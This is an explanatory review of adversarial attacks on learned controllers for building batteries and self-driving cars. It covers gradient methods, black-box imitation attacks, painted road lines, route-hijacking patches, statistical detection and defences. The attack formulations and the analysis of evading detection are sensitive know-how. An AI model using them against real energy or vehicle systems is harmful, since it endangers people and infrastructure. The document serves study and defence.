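# Adversarial Attacks on Learned Continuous Controllers in Energy and Robotics

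## How learned controllers work and how their inputs are attacked

A learned continuous controller is a neural network that takes measurements as input and outputs one or more numbers that control a machine, such as a battery's charging rate, a steering angle or the target positions of a robot's joints. Engineers train such networks when the control rule is hard to write by hand, often because nobody has a good model of the system. As with image classifiers, an attacker who adds small, carefully chosen errors to the inputs can change the output far more than random errors of the same size would.

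Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed this on the battery of one simulated building. Every hour the controller receives 31 numbers, including the outdoor temperature, sunshine, electricity price, forecasts of all three and the battery's state of charge. It outputs how much to charge or discharge, with the aim of lowering and smoothing the building's demand on the grid. The researchers falsified only the controller's inputs. Most inputs ran on a scale from 0 to 1, and none was changed by more than 0.05. One of the controllers then charged the battery when it would have discharged it, or the other way round, in 95.7% of time steps. The reversed commands come at the wrong time but look ordinary, since the battery discharges every day.

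### From measurements to actions

The battery controller was trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) describes the basic scheme. At each step, the controller (most papers say "policy") maps an input to an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward for the result. An episode is a series of these steps, and for the battery it lasts one simulated year. Training adjusts the network to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

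Jaeger and Geiger call the controller's input the state. Attacks are easier to describe if "state" means the physical condition of the system and "observation" means the set of measurements that reaches the controller. The two normally agree, but an attacker makes them differ.

The controller works in a closed loop, because each action helps to determine the next observation. If the battery charges now, the next reading of its state of charge will be higher, although the weather readings will be unaffected. Jaeger and Geiger describe how errors can compound in such a loop even without an attacker. A network that learns to drive from recordings of experts is trained only on examples in which the car is near the middle of the lane. One small mistake moves the car to a position that the recordings do not cover, the next output is worse, and the errors grow until the car leaves the road. A controller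 that gathers its own experience makes such mistakes during training and can learn to recover from them.

Networks produce actions in different ways, and the difference matters a good deal to an attacker. When the controller chooses from a list, such as twenty fixed levels of charging and discharging, the network scores each entry and the controller takes the one with the highest score. When the action is continuous, the network may output the number directly, or it may output the mean of a Gaussian distribution, with a spread that the network also outputs or that training sets separately. During training, the controller explores by drawing its actions at random from that distribution. In operation it often uses only the mean, so with either continuous design the attacker faces a deterministic function that turns measurements into a value on a continuous scale, called a regression output.

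Two training methods recur in this field, and both use a pair of networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the controller itself, and the critic guides its training by estimating how much reward will follow from a given situation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from fresh experience of the current controller and removes the incentive to change the probability of an action by more than a set fraction in one update. PPO can train both continuous and list-based controllers. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the method of the same name (SAC), which reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the controller and adds a bonus for randomness to the reward so that the controller keeps exploring.

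### What the attacker may change

The attacker adds a small number to each measurement on its way to the controller. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) gives a compact statement of this threat model. Write oₜ for the true observation at time t, δₜ for the perturbation, π for the controller and sₜ for the physical state:

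o′ₜ = oₜ + δₜ, where no entry of δₜ is larger than ε in size

aₜ = π(o′ₜ)

sₜ₊₁ follows from sₜ and aₜ

The last line is the most important. A false reading of "battery empty" does not empty the battery. The physical system continues from its true state, so a false reading can cause damage only by changing the controller's action.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attacker may change any single input. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) notes that the problem becomes trivial without such a limit, because an attacker who can replace the whole observation has full control of the controller's input. A sensible budget stays within the plausible error of the sensors. Budgets from different studies are hard to compare. For example, the 2026 robot study applies ε in the raw units of each measurement, whereas the battery attack's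 budget of 0.05 applies mostly to inputs on a 0-to-1 scale.

A white-box attack uses the controller's own parameters, which an attacker might copy from a backup server. A black-box attack works without them. For instance, the attacker may record what the controller observes and does, train a second network to imitate it, and compute the perturbations on the imitation. Assuming white-box access is generous to the attacker, and Broda-Milian and colleagues do so to establish an upper bound on the risk. Both kinds of attack also require the ability to alter the readings. This is more plausible, because two communication protocols commonly used for energy equipment let an intruder on the local network change data in transit.

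### Following the gradient

With the parameters in hand, the attacker can compute how a chosen loss L changes as each input changes. This is the gradient of L with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, and the standard software for training networks computes it cheaply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step:

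x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attacker changes every input by the maximum allowed amount, increasing it where the derivative is positive and decreasing it where the derivative is negative. The size of the derivative doesn't matter because the limit applies to each input separately, so changing a less influential input by less would not allow a larger change to another.

One step is enough if the loss is a straight-line function of the inputs. If it bends, the best direction changes along the way, and a method with many small steps does better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats

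xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ)))

with a step size α smaller than ε. The projection Π enforces the budget: wherever an input has strayed more than ε from its original value, Π moves it back to the nearest permitted value. (The name says descent although the attacker climbs, because raising L is the same as lowering −L.)

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better. They also used PGD to generate training examples, which is the idea behind adversarial training. Their results make PGD a reasonable default for attacking a controller, but they come from image classifiers and do not show that PGD finds the worst perturbation of a controller's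 inputs.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) first used FGSM to attack trained policies, on four Atari games. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy also lowered scores, but by less.

### Why attacks on classifiers do not carry over

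Those Atari policies chose from a list of joystick moves, so Huang and colleagues could treat them almost as classifiers. Much of the literature studies similar settings. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers, and most of the attacks on visual perception it lists target object classifiers, detectors, trackers and segmentation models.

The loss is easy to choose when the target is a classifier. The network scores every label, and the decision boundary between two labels is the set of inputs where their scores tie for highest. An attack succeeds when it pushes the input across a boundary and so changes the label. One family of attacks searches for the smallest perturbation that does this.

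A single continuous output has no class boundary to cross. Almost any perturbation changes the number a little, so a changed output doesn't show that an attack succeeded, and an attacker looking for the smallest successful perturbation must first define success. Attacks that maximise a loss within a fixed limit on perturbation size still work, but the attacker has to choose the loss.

Researchers have used several criteria for attacks on continuous outputs. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) looks for the largest deviation within the perturbation budget. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) counts an attack as successful if the output moves by at least a minimum deviation θ. Neither criterion specifies the direction of the deviation. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) does specify it. Its attack on models that estimate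 a quantity from brain signals must push the output at least t above the true value or, in the mirrored version, at least t below it.

The direction of an error in a controller's output can matter more than its size. Suppose a battery should charge at 0.3 of its full rate. An attack that adds 0.4 makes it charge at 0.7, while one that subtracts 0.4 makes it discharge at 0.1. The squared error is the same, but only the second attack reverses what the battery is doing. When a controller chooses from a list of actions, the effect of an attack can depend on which action replaces the original. Broda-Milian and colleagues changed nearly every choice of such a battery controller with little effect on consumption, because the new choice was often a neighbouring level of charging.

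The squared error also gives FGSM no direction to follow when the attacker wants to push the output away from its original value, because both the error and its derivative are zero at the starting point. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that supplies a direction by drawing a random target action within 0.00005 of the original and changing the observation to move the action towards it. With a single output, however, chance decides whether the action goes up or down, so the variant is poorly suited to reversing a battery. The same paper also describes following the gradient that lowers the critic's estimate of how good the action is. This aims at harm more directly, if the attacker has the critic and its estimates are accurate.

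*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) points out that an attack can miss the attacker's target value and still harm the victim, so a score that counts only the attacker's successes would overstate the model's robustness.

### A linear controller whose sign reverses

An invented example shows how small errors add up. Let the battery controller be a plain weighted sum of its n inputs:

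a = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive a means charging, a negative a means discharging, and 1 is the full rate. Say a is positive and the attacker wants it negative. Where a weight is positive, the attacker lowers that input by ε; where it is negative, the attacker raises the input by ε. Each change lowers a by ε|wᵢ|, and the changes add. The largest possible shift is therefore

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

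and the attacker can reverse the sign exactly when |a| is smaller than this.

If the controller has 31 inputs, weights of size 0.5 with mixed signs, and a budget of ε = 0.03, the shift is 31 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.465. A command to charge at 0.3 becomes a command to discharge at 0.165. A command to charge at 0.6 becomes a command to charge at 0.135, less than a quarter of the intended rate.

If sensor noise instead adds an independent random error to each input, uniform between −0.03 and 0.03, each error has a standard deviation of 0.03/√3, or about 0.017. The errors partly cancel in the sum, so the shift in the output has a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.017 × √31, or about 0.05. An attacker with the same limits can shift the output by almost ten times that amount. Noise would have to shift the output by about six standard deviations to turn the 0.3 command negative.

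The gap widens as inputs are added, because the chosen shift grows with n and the random one only with √n. With 10,000 equally weighted inputs, about the number of pixels in a very small picture, the chosen shift is about 170 times the random one. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for images and noted that random noise with zero mean often has essentially no effect on such a sum. So a controller can pass every test with random noise and still be easy to attack. In the battery study, noise of up to 0.2 per input did no significant harm to a controller that chose from a list.

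### Nonlinear controllers in a closed loop

The simple threshold for a weighted sum does not apply to a neural network, but a local version does. Near a given observation, the network's output is roughly a linear function whose weights are its derivatives, so a small budget ε shifts the action by about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. These derivatives vary between observations, so the same controller's action can be much easier to reverse at noon than at midnight. The estimate may fail over larger distances, which is why PGD takes many steps. Still, Huang and colleagues attribute FGSM's success to the surprisingly large linear pieces that often make up deep networks.

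Finding a perturbation that reverses the controller's action proves that the controller is vulnerable at that observation, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists, because the search may have been too weak.

In a closed loop, the rate at which an attack reverses commands is an incomplete measure of the harm it does. In the linear example, the easiest commands to reverse are the weakest ones, with |a| near zero, and for a battery these usually matter least at that moment. An attack can therefore reverse many commands and do only modest harm. Conversely, a few wrong actions at a critical point can make a walking robot fall. Studies therefore also report adversarial regret, which is the performance a controller loses over a whole episode under attack, compared with the same controller when it is not attacked.

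FGSM and PGD treat each time step as a separate problem. The attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020), a study of delivery vehicles, came from computer vision and likewise ignored the connection between one time step and the next. They lowered the average score over 52 trips but were not guaranteed to do harm on every trip. An attacker who plans ahead might accept a harmless-looking action now to bring the system into a state where a later error does more damage. The same paper proposes training a second network to do this, and predicts that it would cause the same loss with smaller and less frequent perturbations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) builds such an adversary, trained to minimize the return over the whole episode rather than maximize the error at any one step.

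## Steering a car from camera images

The simplest learned controller in this field takes one camera image and returns one number, the steering angle. A negative angle means left and a positive one means right, so reversing the sign turns the car the wrong way. Two groups attacked such networks in 2019. One judged its results by the error in the angle on recorded images, and the other by where a simulated car ended up.

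### Raising the error on recorded images

In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict steering angles from camera images. They used 33,608 images from a car's centre camera, each paired with the steering angle at that moment, and shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels. The data came from a public competition run by Udacity, an online education company. In their white-box attack, the attacker has taken over one of the onboard computers and sends altered camera images across the car's internal network, which doesn't check who sent a message.

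For an image x with true angle y, the attacker looks for the perturbation σ that minimises

‖σ‖₂ − c · (F(x + σ) − y)²

where F is the steering network and every pixel must stay in its valid range. The first term is the size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The second is the squared error, which the attacker wants to be large. There is no fixed budget ε here. The constant c sets how much extra perturbation a given increase in error is worth, so a small c gives nearly invisible changes and a large c gives bigger errors. After a binary search, the researchers settled on c = 100.

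The squared error is measured from the true angle, so its derivative is zero at the start only if the network's prediction is perfect. Otherwise, the network's existing error determines which way the attack first pushes. If the prediction is already slightly too far right, following the gradient moves it further right. The attacker gets a larger error but doesn't choose its direction, whereas Broda-Milian and colleagues designed their attack on the battery to reverse each command.

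Chernikova and colleagues tried this attack on 100 images. It multiplied the squared error by a median of 2.43, by about 21 at the 90th percentile and by 69 at most. The perturbations were small, with 90% below 0.57 in size. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 49,152 colour values in an image, changes each value by less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

The ratios make the errors seem larger than they were because they compare squared errors. The error itself grew by a factor of about 1.6 at the median and 8.3 at the maximum. A ratio can also be huge simply because the original error was close to zero. The dataset divides steering angles by 25, so the largest squared error under attack, 0.014, corresponds to an error of about 3 degrees.

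Some of the paper's error figures are inconsistent. The network's overall mean squared error is 0.03, yet the largest error on the unaltered test images is 0.002, perhaps because those images were unusually easy. It is harder to explain why one attacked image has a squared error of 0.05 when the stated maximum is 0.014. The attack moved that image's predicted angle from −4.25° to −2.25°, a shift of 0.08 on the scaled angles. The squared error before the attack was 0.0016, so the error was 0.04. The attack could therefore have raised the error to at most 0.12, which is 0.0144 when squared, so the 0.05 is probably a mistake.

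If so, the squared error on this image rose by up to nine times, but the car would still have steered left, about half as sharply.

The same researchers also trained a version of the network that classified steering as left, straight or right, with angles within 3.75° of zero counted as straight. Under this scheme −4.25° is "left" and −2.25° is "straight", so the same two-degree change would count as a fully successful attack. A perturbation of size 0.82 was also enough to make this classifier output any class the attacker chose.

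### Painting lines on a simulated road

Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, objected that researchers usually judged attacks by prediction error on static images or a fixed set of views. They wanted a physical result, such as a crash. Their attacker paints black lines on the road, which a human driver would probably take for tyre marks, and cannot touch the camera feed. They tested the attack in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on the two driving networks that came with it, one trained by imitating human drivers and the other by reinforcement learning.

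A gradient attack that alters every pixel is no use to someone with a paintbrush. The researchers instead described each pattern by a few numbers: its position across the road, its rotation and, for a pair of parallel lines, the gap between them. They ran a drive in the simulator for each pattern and added up the steering angles θₜ over all the frames in which the pattern was visible:

to crash to the right, choose the pattern that maximises Σ θₜ

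to crash to the left, choose the pattern that minimises Σ θₜ

This objective keeps the sign, so the attacker can choose a side.

Right turns were the easiest to attack. In one of them, the lines changed the imitation network's steering output from +0.58 (right) to −0.18 (left). To find out why, the researchers traced the network's strongest internal activations back to the pixels that caused them. These pixels lay mostly along the double yellow line in the middle of the road without the attack, but on the attack's painted lines with it. The second pattern resembled that of an ordinary left turn, where the network follows the kerb and outputs −0.24. The researchers think the network mistook the lines for a kerb. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one frame of each kind.

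*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019), a longer paper from the same group, uses Bayesian optimisation to find successful patterns in fewer drives. Each drive takes 20 to 40 seconds to simulate, and trying two independent lines at the original resolution would take 12,960 drives. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, then tries the pattern with the highest expected improvement on the best one found. With 1,000 drives each, it found more successful patterns than random search or grid search on left turns, straight roads and right turns. It did better only after its first 400 drives, which were random. A dense enough grid would eventually find at least as many attacks, but it would take more drives.

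They also compared three quantities for the search to maximise: the sum of steering angles (with the sign set by the side of the intended crash), the distance between the attacked and normal paths, and the absolute difference between the attacked and normal steering angles, summed over the frames. The table gives the percentage of 600 Bayesian search drives in which the car entered the opposite lane, then the percentage in which it hit something. A drive can count towards both.

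| Quantity maximised | Left turn | Straight road | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 24.5 / 9.5 |
| Distance from normal path | 35.4 / 0 | 76.2 / 2.5 | 40.2 / 24.0 |
| Absolute steering difference | 99.8 / 0 | 77.3 / 7.5 | 100 / 95.2 |

The 95.2% success rate comes from a Bayesian search that keeps returning to the kinds of pattern that have already worked, so it should be much higher than the rate at which randomly painted lines would make a car crash. The comparison between scenarios is more informative. No left turn ended in a collision under any objective, while nearly every right turn did under the most effective one.

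### From a wrong angle to a wrong path

Maximising the sum of steering angles almost completely failed on a straight road because the imitation network drove in a closed loop and could correct the car's course. Its training had included drives from randomly shifted starting positions, so it had learned to steer back towards its lane. When an attack worked, the car first swung to one side and then the network corrected, so the positive and negative angles cancelled and the sum was similar to that of a normal drive. In left turns, a successful attack could also change the throttle, which the steering sum does not measure. Maximising the absolute difference in steering angles avoids the cancelling, but the attacker can no longer choose which way the car goes.

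None of this can happen on recorded images, because the network's output doesn't affect the next image. The errors that Chernikova and colleagues measured show that a small perturbation can change the steering angle, but not whether a car would leave its lane. An error of three degrees in one frame might be harmless, while three degrees to the same side for several seconds could put the car in oncoming traffic. The collisions in the simulator are the result that bears on safety, although the networks were simple and nothing checked their output.

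Making the car take the wrong turn was much harder than making it crash. Boloor and colleagues recorded the steering for a different turn at a junction and searched for lines that made the car reproduce it, counting only drives without a collision or other infraction. The lines made the car turn right instead of left in 14.3% of attempts and left instead of right in 1.4%, but never made it turn left when it should have gone straight.

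### Attacks on more complete driving systems

Later work on recorded video put the missing direction into the loss. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, computed a single perturbation for all the frames of a short driving video. For steering, each frame contributes

(1/β) · exp(−d · (F(x + τ) − F(x)) / β)

where τ is the shared perturbation, β controls the sharpness of the curve, and d is +1 to push right or −1 to push left. The attacker minimises the sum over the frames. This loss has a useful slope from the very first step, and it shrinks quickly for frames that have already moved the right way, so the stubborn frames get most of the attention. (A second term does the same for acceleration.)

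With no pixel changed by more than 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, the attack moved the steering of two networks by an average of 29.2° and 25.6° in simulated videos. One-step FGSM moved it by about 1° under the same limit. On real videos, the average was only 3.54°, with a limit of 5 and a third network that also used motion data, which the attacker did not change. An older attack that follows the absolute steering error pushed this third network the wrong way in three of seven real videos. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ignoring the sign may be the cause, although another of the attacks they compared had the same problem in four. All of these errors were measured on recorded video.

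Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, show that a driving agent can have several components between a network's error and the car's movement. They used printed patches, which researchers have also used against robot arms, to attack agents from a public CARLA competition. Two of the agents, TCP and NEAT, use a network to predict waypoints, which are positions the car should pass through. A conventional feedback controller turns the waypoints into steering commands. If the waypoints point too far from the next GPS target, a separate rule overrides them and steers the car towards the target.

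The patches changed the predicted direction, but the cars stayed in their lanes. The researchers then replaced the prediction with a constant left turn, a larger change than any patch could achieve, and the cars still stayed in their lanes. When they switched off TCP's rules, the patch caused a lane violation. NEAT resisted even without its rules, probably because of its feedback controller. However, patches designed to stop the car worked on both agents and on a third. The tests show that these safeguards can work, but they covered only two places in one simulated town, which is too few to show that the safeguards usually will.

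A fixed patch also gives the attacker only one try. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues put the patch on a screen at the back of a car driving about 12 metres ahead of the victim car. The attacker prepares patches for five steering angles, from 18° left to 18° right. During the drive, a camera tracks the victim, and the system calculates a steering correction from the victim's distance from the attacker's chosen route and its heading error. The screen then shows the patch whose angle is closest to that correction. This closed loop stops the victim's attempts to recover from undoing the attack.

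The attack took the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes, both for TCP and for a newer agent that combines vision and language. The result for TCP seems to contradict Wong's. One likely reason is that the patch moves and changes. Another is that Sun and colleagues describe a feedback controller in their version of TCP but no GPS rule that can overrule the network. Their main simulated tests also don't include a lead car with a blank screen, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the victim following a vehicle.

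In an indoor test, a small real car set to drive straight had an average steering angle of +1.4° without a patch, −20.5° with the "left" patch and +13.1° with the "right" patch. In simulation, a defence that smooths suspicious parts of the image cut successful hijackings from 13 of 14 routes to 9, but on the four additional routes where the attack failed, the car had already covered 98 to 99% of the attacker's route.

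Some recent planners score a fixed set of up to 16,384 candidate paths and take the best, instead of outputting a steering value, so attacking them is more like attacking a classifier. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, found that the scores of competing paths are often close. Their attack uses a loss that rewards driving forward regardless of traffic, drifting sideways and braking suddenly. Using PGD on the front camera with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, they got collision rates of 25.8% to 50.7% across four planners, and did better than attacks that only maximised the network's training loss. The sideways term uses the absolute distance, so here too the attack rewards leaving the lane on either side.

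Defences can also do well on recordings but fail in closed-loop driving. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares ways of training two planners on dangerous traffic scenes. Training on scenes designed around each planner's own weaknesses cut closed-loop collision rates from 28.0% to 12.2% for one planner and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the other. Training on dangerous scenes not aimed at either planner gave the second planner its lowest collision rate on replayed recordings, but its closed-loop collision rate was 38.8%, slightly higher than with no extra training.

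## Detecting and resisting attacks on the battery controller

The attack that reversed 95.7% of the battery's commands used the controller's own parameters and was not designed to make the false readings look real. This "bifurcated" attack gives the network a second output equal to minus the first, so that PGD pushes the action towards the opposite sign. Broda-Milian and colleagues also tried a less conspicuous version, one that works without the parameters, and two ways of making the controller harder to attack. *The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, gives many of the details.

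### Hiding the false readings

The less conspicuous attack targeted the same controller, which the researchers had trained with SAC, but used a budget of 0.03 instead of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. This lets the attacker change the outdoor temperature by up to 0.8°C, the battery's state of charge by up to 3 percentage points and the electricity price by up to one cent per kilowatt-hour. Most readings change by about as much, or more, every hour. On the same scale, the average hourly change is 0.026 for temperature and 0.082 for the state of charge.

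The attacker did not change the clock, calendar or building solar generation inputs. Net electricity consumption had a much smaller budget of 0.00048, because the simulator scales it differently and an error of 0.03 would have been many times the reading itself. The attack also kept every input between 0 and 1, since it could otherwise produce readings such as negative sunlight, which would be easy to notice. This limit reduced the harm by more than a third.

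To check whether a year of false observations resembled a year of real ones, the researchers used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity score, which is close to 1 for two nearly identical observations and close to 0 for very different ones. For two sets of observations A and B,

MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 · (average similarity between A and B)

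If both sets come from the same source, an observation in A is about as similar to those in B as to the others in A, and the result is close to zero. The test also uses 10,000 random resamplings to estimate a p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. A low p-value suggests that the sets have different sources.

The researchers needed to know what results the test gives on data nobody has tampered with, but the weather made this difficult. The test often found a difference between one month, week or day and the next, and even between the odd and even hours. The researchers then split each day at random into two groups of 12 hours and put one group in each set. The test found no difference between these sets, and the researchers used 100 such splits to establish the normal range of results.

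The false observations had an MMD of 0.00023, lower than that of any clean division, and a p-value of 0.39, so they passed the test. The building's electricity consumption rose by nearly 10% but was still lower than it would have been without a controller.

Broda-Milian and colleagues call this the best case for the defender, who would normally have only past data for comparison. It also helps the attacker in one respect. Each false observation is a real one with small errors added, so the two sets cover the same hours and weather and are bound to be more alike than two random halves of a year. Two similar attacks had p-values of 1.0, which independent samples would almost never produce. Passing the test therefore shows that the attack barely changed the overall spread of readings, which is a fairly weak kind of stealth.

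The attack showed up when the researchers ran the same test on how much each reading changed from one hour to the next, which gave a p-value of zero. PGD works out each hour's errors separately, so the temperature might read 0.8°C too high at noon and 0.8°C too low at one o'clock, which adds 1.6°C to the apparent change. Under attack, hourly temperature changes averaged about 1.5 times their normal size. Forecasts can show a similar inconsistency, because the attack can push a forecast one way and the later reading the other. The altered data also had occasional spikes of sunshine at night.

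An alarm based on hourly changes would be harder to build than this result suggests. The test compared a whole year of attacked data with the same year unattacked, but an attacker who wants a single spike in demand may need only a few false readings. A single hour reveals little, because 97.6% of the hourly changes stayed inside the normal range. An attacker could also limit how much the errors change from one hour to the next, although Broda-Milian and colleagues didn't test how much harm such an attack would still do.

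Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, written for an IEEE task force, that attackers who adapt in this way are a general problem for fixed defences. They favour changing the detector or the grid's own settings from time to time, because an attacker with months to probe a detector can learn to get past it. Their evidence comes from neural networks that detect false grid measurements. Simple gradient attacks on these networks did badly because the altered measurements violated the physical relations between readings before they fooled the network, but more elaborate attacks got past both the network and a check of those relations. A battery also allows a physical check, since its state of charge should follow from the previous hour's command.

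### Attacking without the parameters

For the black-box attack, Broda-Milian and colleagues trained an imitator of the controller on one simulated year of recorded observations and actions. Anyone able to alter the observations could probably collect such data. They assumed no knowledge of the controller's design and chose the imitator's design by trying 400 combinations of settings. They trained the final imitator on the whole year because holding back data for testing would have left part of a season out of the training data.

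The attacker then gives the imitator the same reversed second output and uses the imitator's gradient to attack the real controller. One FGSM step did more harm than many smaller steps. The researchers attribute this to the imitator's loss having a different shape from the real controller's, so a careful search for the imitator's worst error misses the real controller's worst error.

The attack needed a budget of about 0.06 to cancel all the electricity savings of the SAC controller, and about 0.05 to do the same to a continuous controller trained with PPO. (The paper's text attributes the 0.05 to a list-based controller, evidently by mistake.) The PPO controller that chooses from a list of 20 charging levels kept some of its savings until the budget reached about 0.13, which means temperature errors of up to 3.5°C and state-of-charge errors of 13 percentage points. All three budgets are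 well above 0.03, the level beyond which Broda-Milian and colleagues found attacks statistically detectable. On these results, an attacker without the controller's parameters can cancel its benefit only by introducing errors that a defender has some chance of noticing.

An attacker who can query the controller freely doesn't even need the imitator. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, the attacker moved each of the seven inputs to a delivery vehicle's controller up and down by 0.0001 and estimated the gradient from the 14 outputs. The attack did almost exactly as much harm as one that used the true gradient. This method is fast for a controller that reads a handful of measurements, but it would be slow for camera images, which have thousands of inputs.

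### Choosing from a list of charging levels

The list-based controller also did well against the constrained white-box attack. The table gives the three controllers' adversarial regret, scaled so that 1 is the value for the same building without a controller. Ramping measures how sharply the building's demand changes from hour to hour.

| Controller | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
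|---|---|---|---|
| List-based PPO | 0.025 | 0.06 | 0.142 |
| Continuous PPO | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| SAC (continuous) | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

Under attack, the list-based controller lost about a quarter as much performance on consumption as the continuous PPO controller. Its advantage was smaller for ramping, where it did slightly worse than SAC. Without an attack, it performed about as well as SAC, so the protection did not seem to reduce normal performance. Broda-Milian and colleagues conclude that the list of actions, rather than the training algorithm, makes the controller robust, because PPO trained both the best and the worst controller for consumption.

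But the two PPO controllers also differed in how they were trained. The continuous one kept learning to leave the battery idle. To match the others, it needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward, which penalised storing energy when consumption was high. Either change could have made it more sensitive to small errors in its inputs. The SAC controller had the same amount of training as the list-based one but used another algorithm. Both continuous controllers lost more in consumption, which makes the conclusion plausible, but separating the effect of the list from the other differences would require several controllers of each kind, trained with the same reward.

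The attack may also have been weaker against the list-based controller. PGD ran for the same number of steps and with nearly the same input limits on every controller, but the losses differed. For a continuous controller, the loss keeps improving as the action moves further past zero, so PGD pushes towards full charge or full discharge. For the list-based controller, the loss compares the best score among the charging levels with the best among the discharging levels. Any discharging level counts as success, including the gentlest, so the loss does not push PGD towards the most harmful one.

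Broda-Milian considers a direct attack, which does not use the second output, the better comparison because only the loss then differs between the two controllers. With a budget of 0.05, this attack reversed 27.4% of the SAC controller's commands and 4.2% of the list-based controller's. But the loss for SAC rewards a large change in the action, while the loss for the list-based controller rewards any change of level, and a neighbouring level is usually the easiest to reach. The attack would therefore probably reverse far more of the SAC controller's commands even if the two networks were equally sensitive.

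The bifurcated attack aims for a reversal in both cases, but it reversed only 26.1% of the list-based controller's commands. This is better evidence that the controller resists attack, though the search may not have found the worst errors. Auto-conjugate gradient is a more advanced attack that beat PGD in direct attacks on this controller. When bifurcated, it changed 36.6% of the controller's actions, even with ten times as many steps as bifurcated PGD, which changed 62.8%. Broda-Milian took this as a sign that the loss was not the best one for raising consumption and that another attack might do more harm within the same budget. One candidate is a loss based on the average charging rate, with each level weighted by the probability the controller gives it. This loss would reward strong reversals more than weak ones.

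If the list does protect the battery, the protection probably comes from how the network learns to score the levels, not from their coarseness. Rounding a continuous command to the nearest of 20 levels would hardly hinder an attack that turns strong charging into strong discharging.

In contrast, *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) reports that attacks behaved similarly on controllers that choose from a list of actions and controllers with continuous actions. The continuous ones were PPO controllers for two simulated walking bodies. But the two groups had different tasks, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the list either.

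### Training against a learned adversary

The other defence was alternating training (ATLA), in which the controller and a learned adversary train in turns. Zeng, Qiu and Sun had already applied it in 2022 to controllers for several buildings in the CityLearn simulator and tested it against a learned adversary. Broda-Milian and colleagues, who used the same simulator, asked whether it would also help against gradient attacks.

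Choosing the adversary's budget was difficult. When the researchers based it on the largest hourly changes in each reading, the controller learned not to use the battery, which made it useless even though an attacker couldn't make it any worse. When they cut the budget to about a quarter of that, the adversary could no longer do any harm, so the controller had nothing to learn from it. They settled on a budget that was still large, letting the adversary change the temperature by 0.16 of its range, the state of charge by 0.32 and the electricity price by 0.52, compared with 0.03 in the constrained attack.

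The resulting list-based controller lost almost nothing to a learned adversary, even one it had not been trained against. It also lost less than the ordinary controller under every gradient attack, because the training made the changed actions less harmful. The attacks still changed its actions about as often. The constrained attack changed 44.7% of them, compared with 39.0% for the ordinary controller.

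An analysis of the inputs suggests that the trained controller resisted attacks by relying more on the time of day, which the adversary could not alter, and less on the state of charge and the building's current demand. Demand is only loosely related to the time of day, so the controller lost some accuracy in exchange for more reliable inputs.

When not under attack, the trained controller performed worse than the ordinary one on every measure. For electricity consumption, this loss was large enough to cancel the benefit of training. When both controllers faced a gradient attack that merely changed their choice of level, the trained one still used more electricity. It did better on daily peaks and ramping while under attack. Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore don't recommend alternating training as a general defence against white-box attacks on this battery. They think it might suit a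 large storage plant, where an attack could affect the grid and a small daily loss might be worth accepting.

The evidence for alternating training is stronger against the imitator attack. Adding the reversed second output to this attack greatly increased the harm to the ordinary controller, but increased the harm to the trained controller by less than half as much. This matters because the imitator attack needs only recorded data, which makes it the more likely attack in practice.

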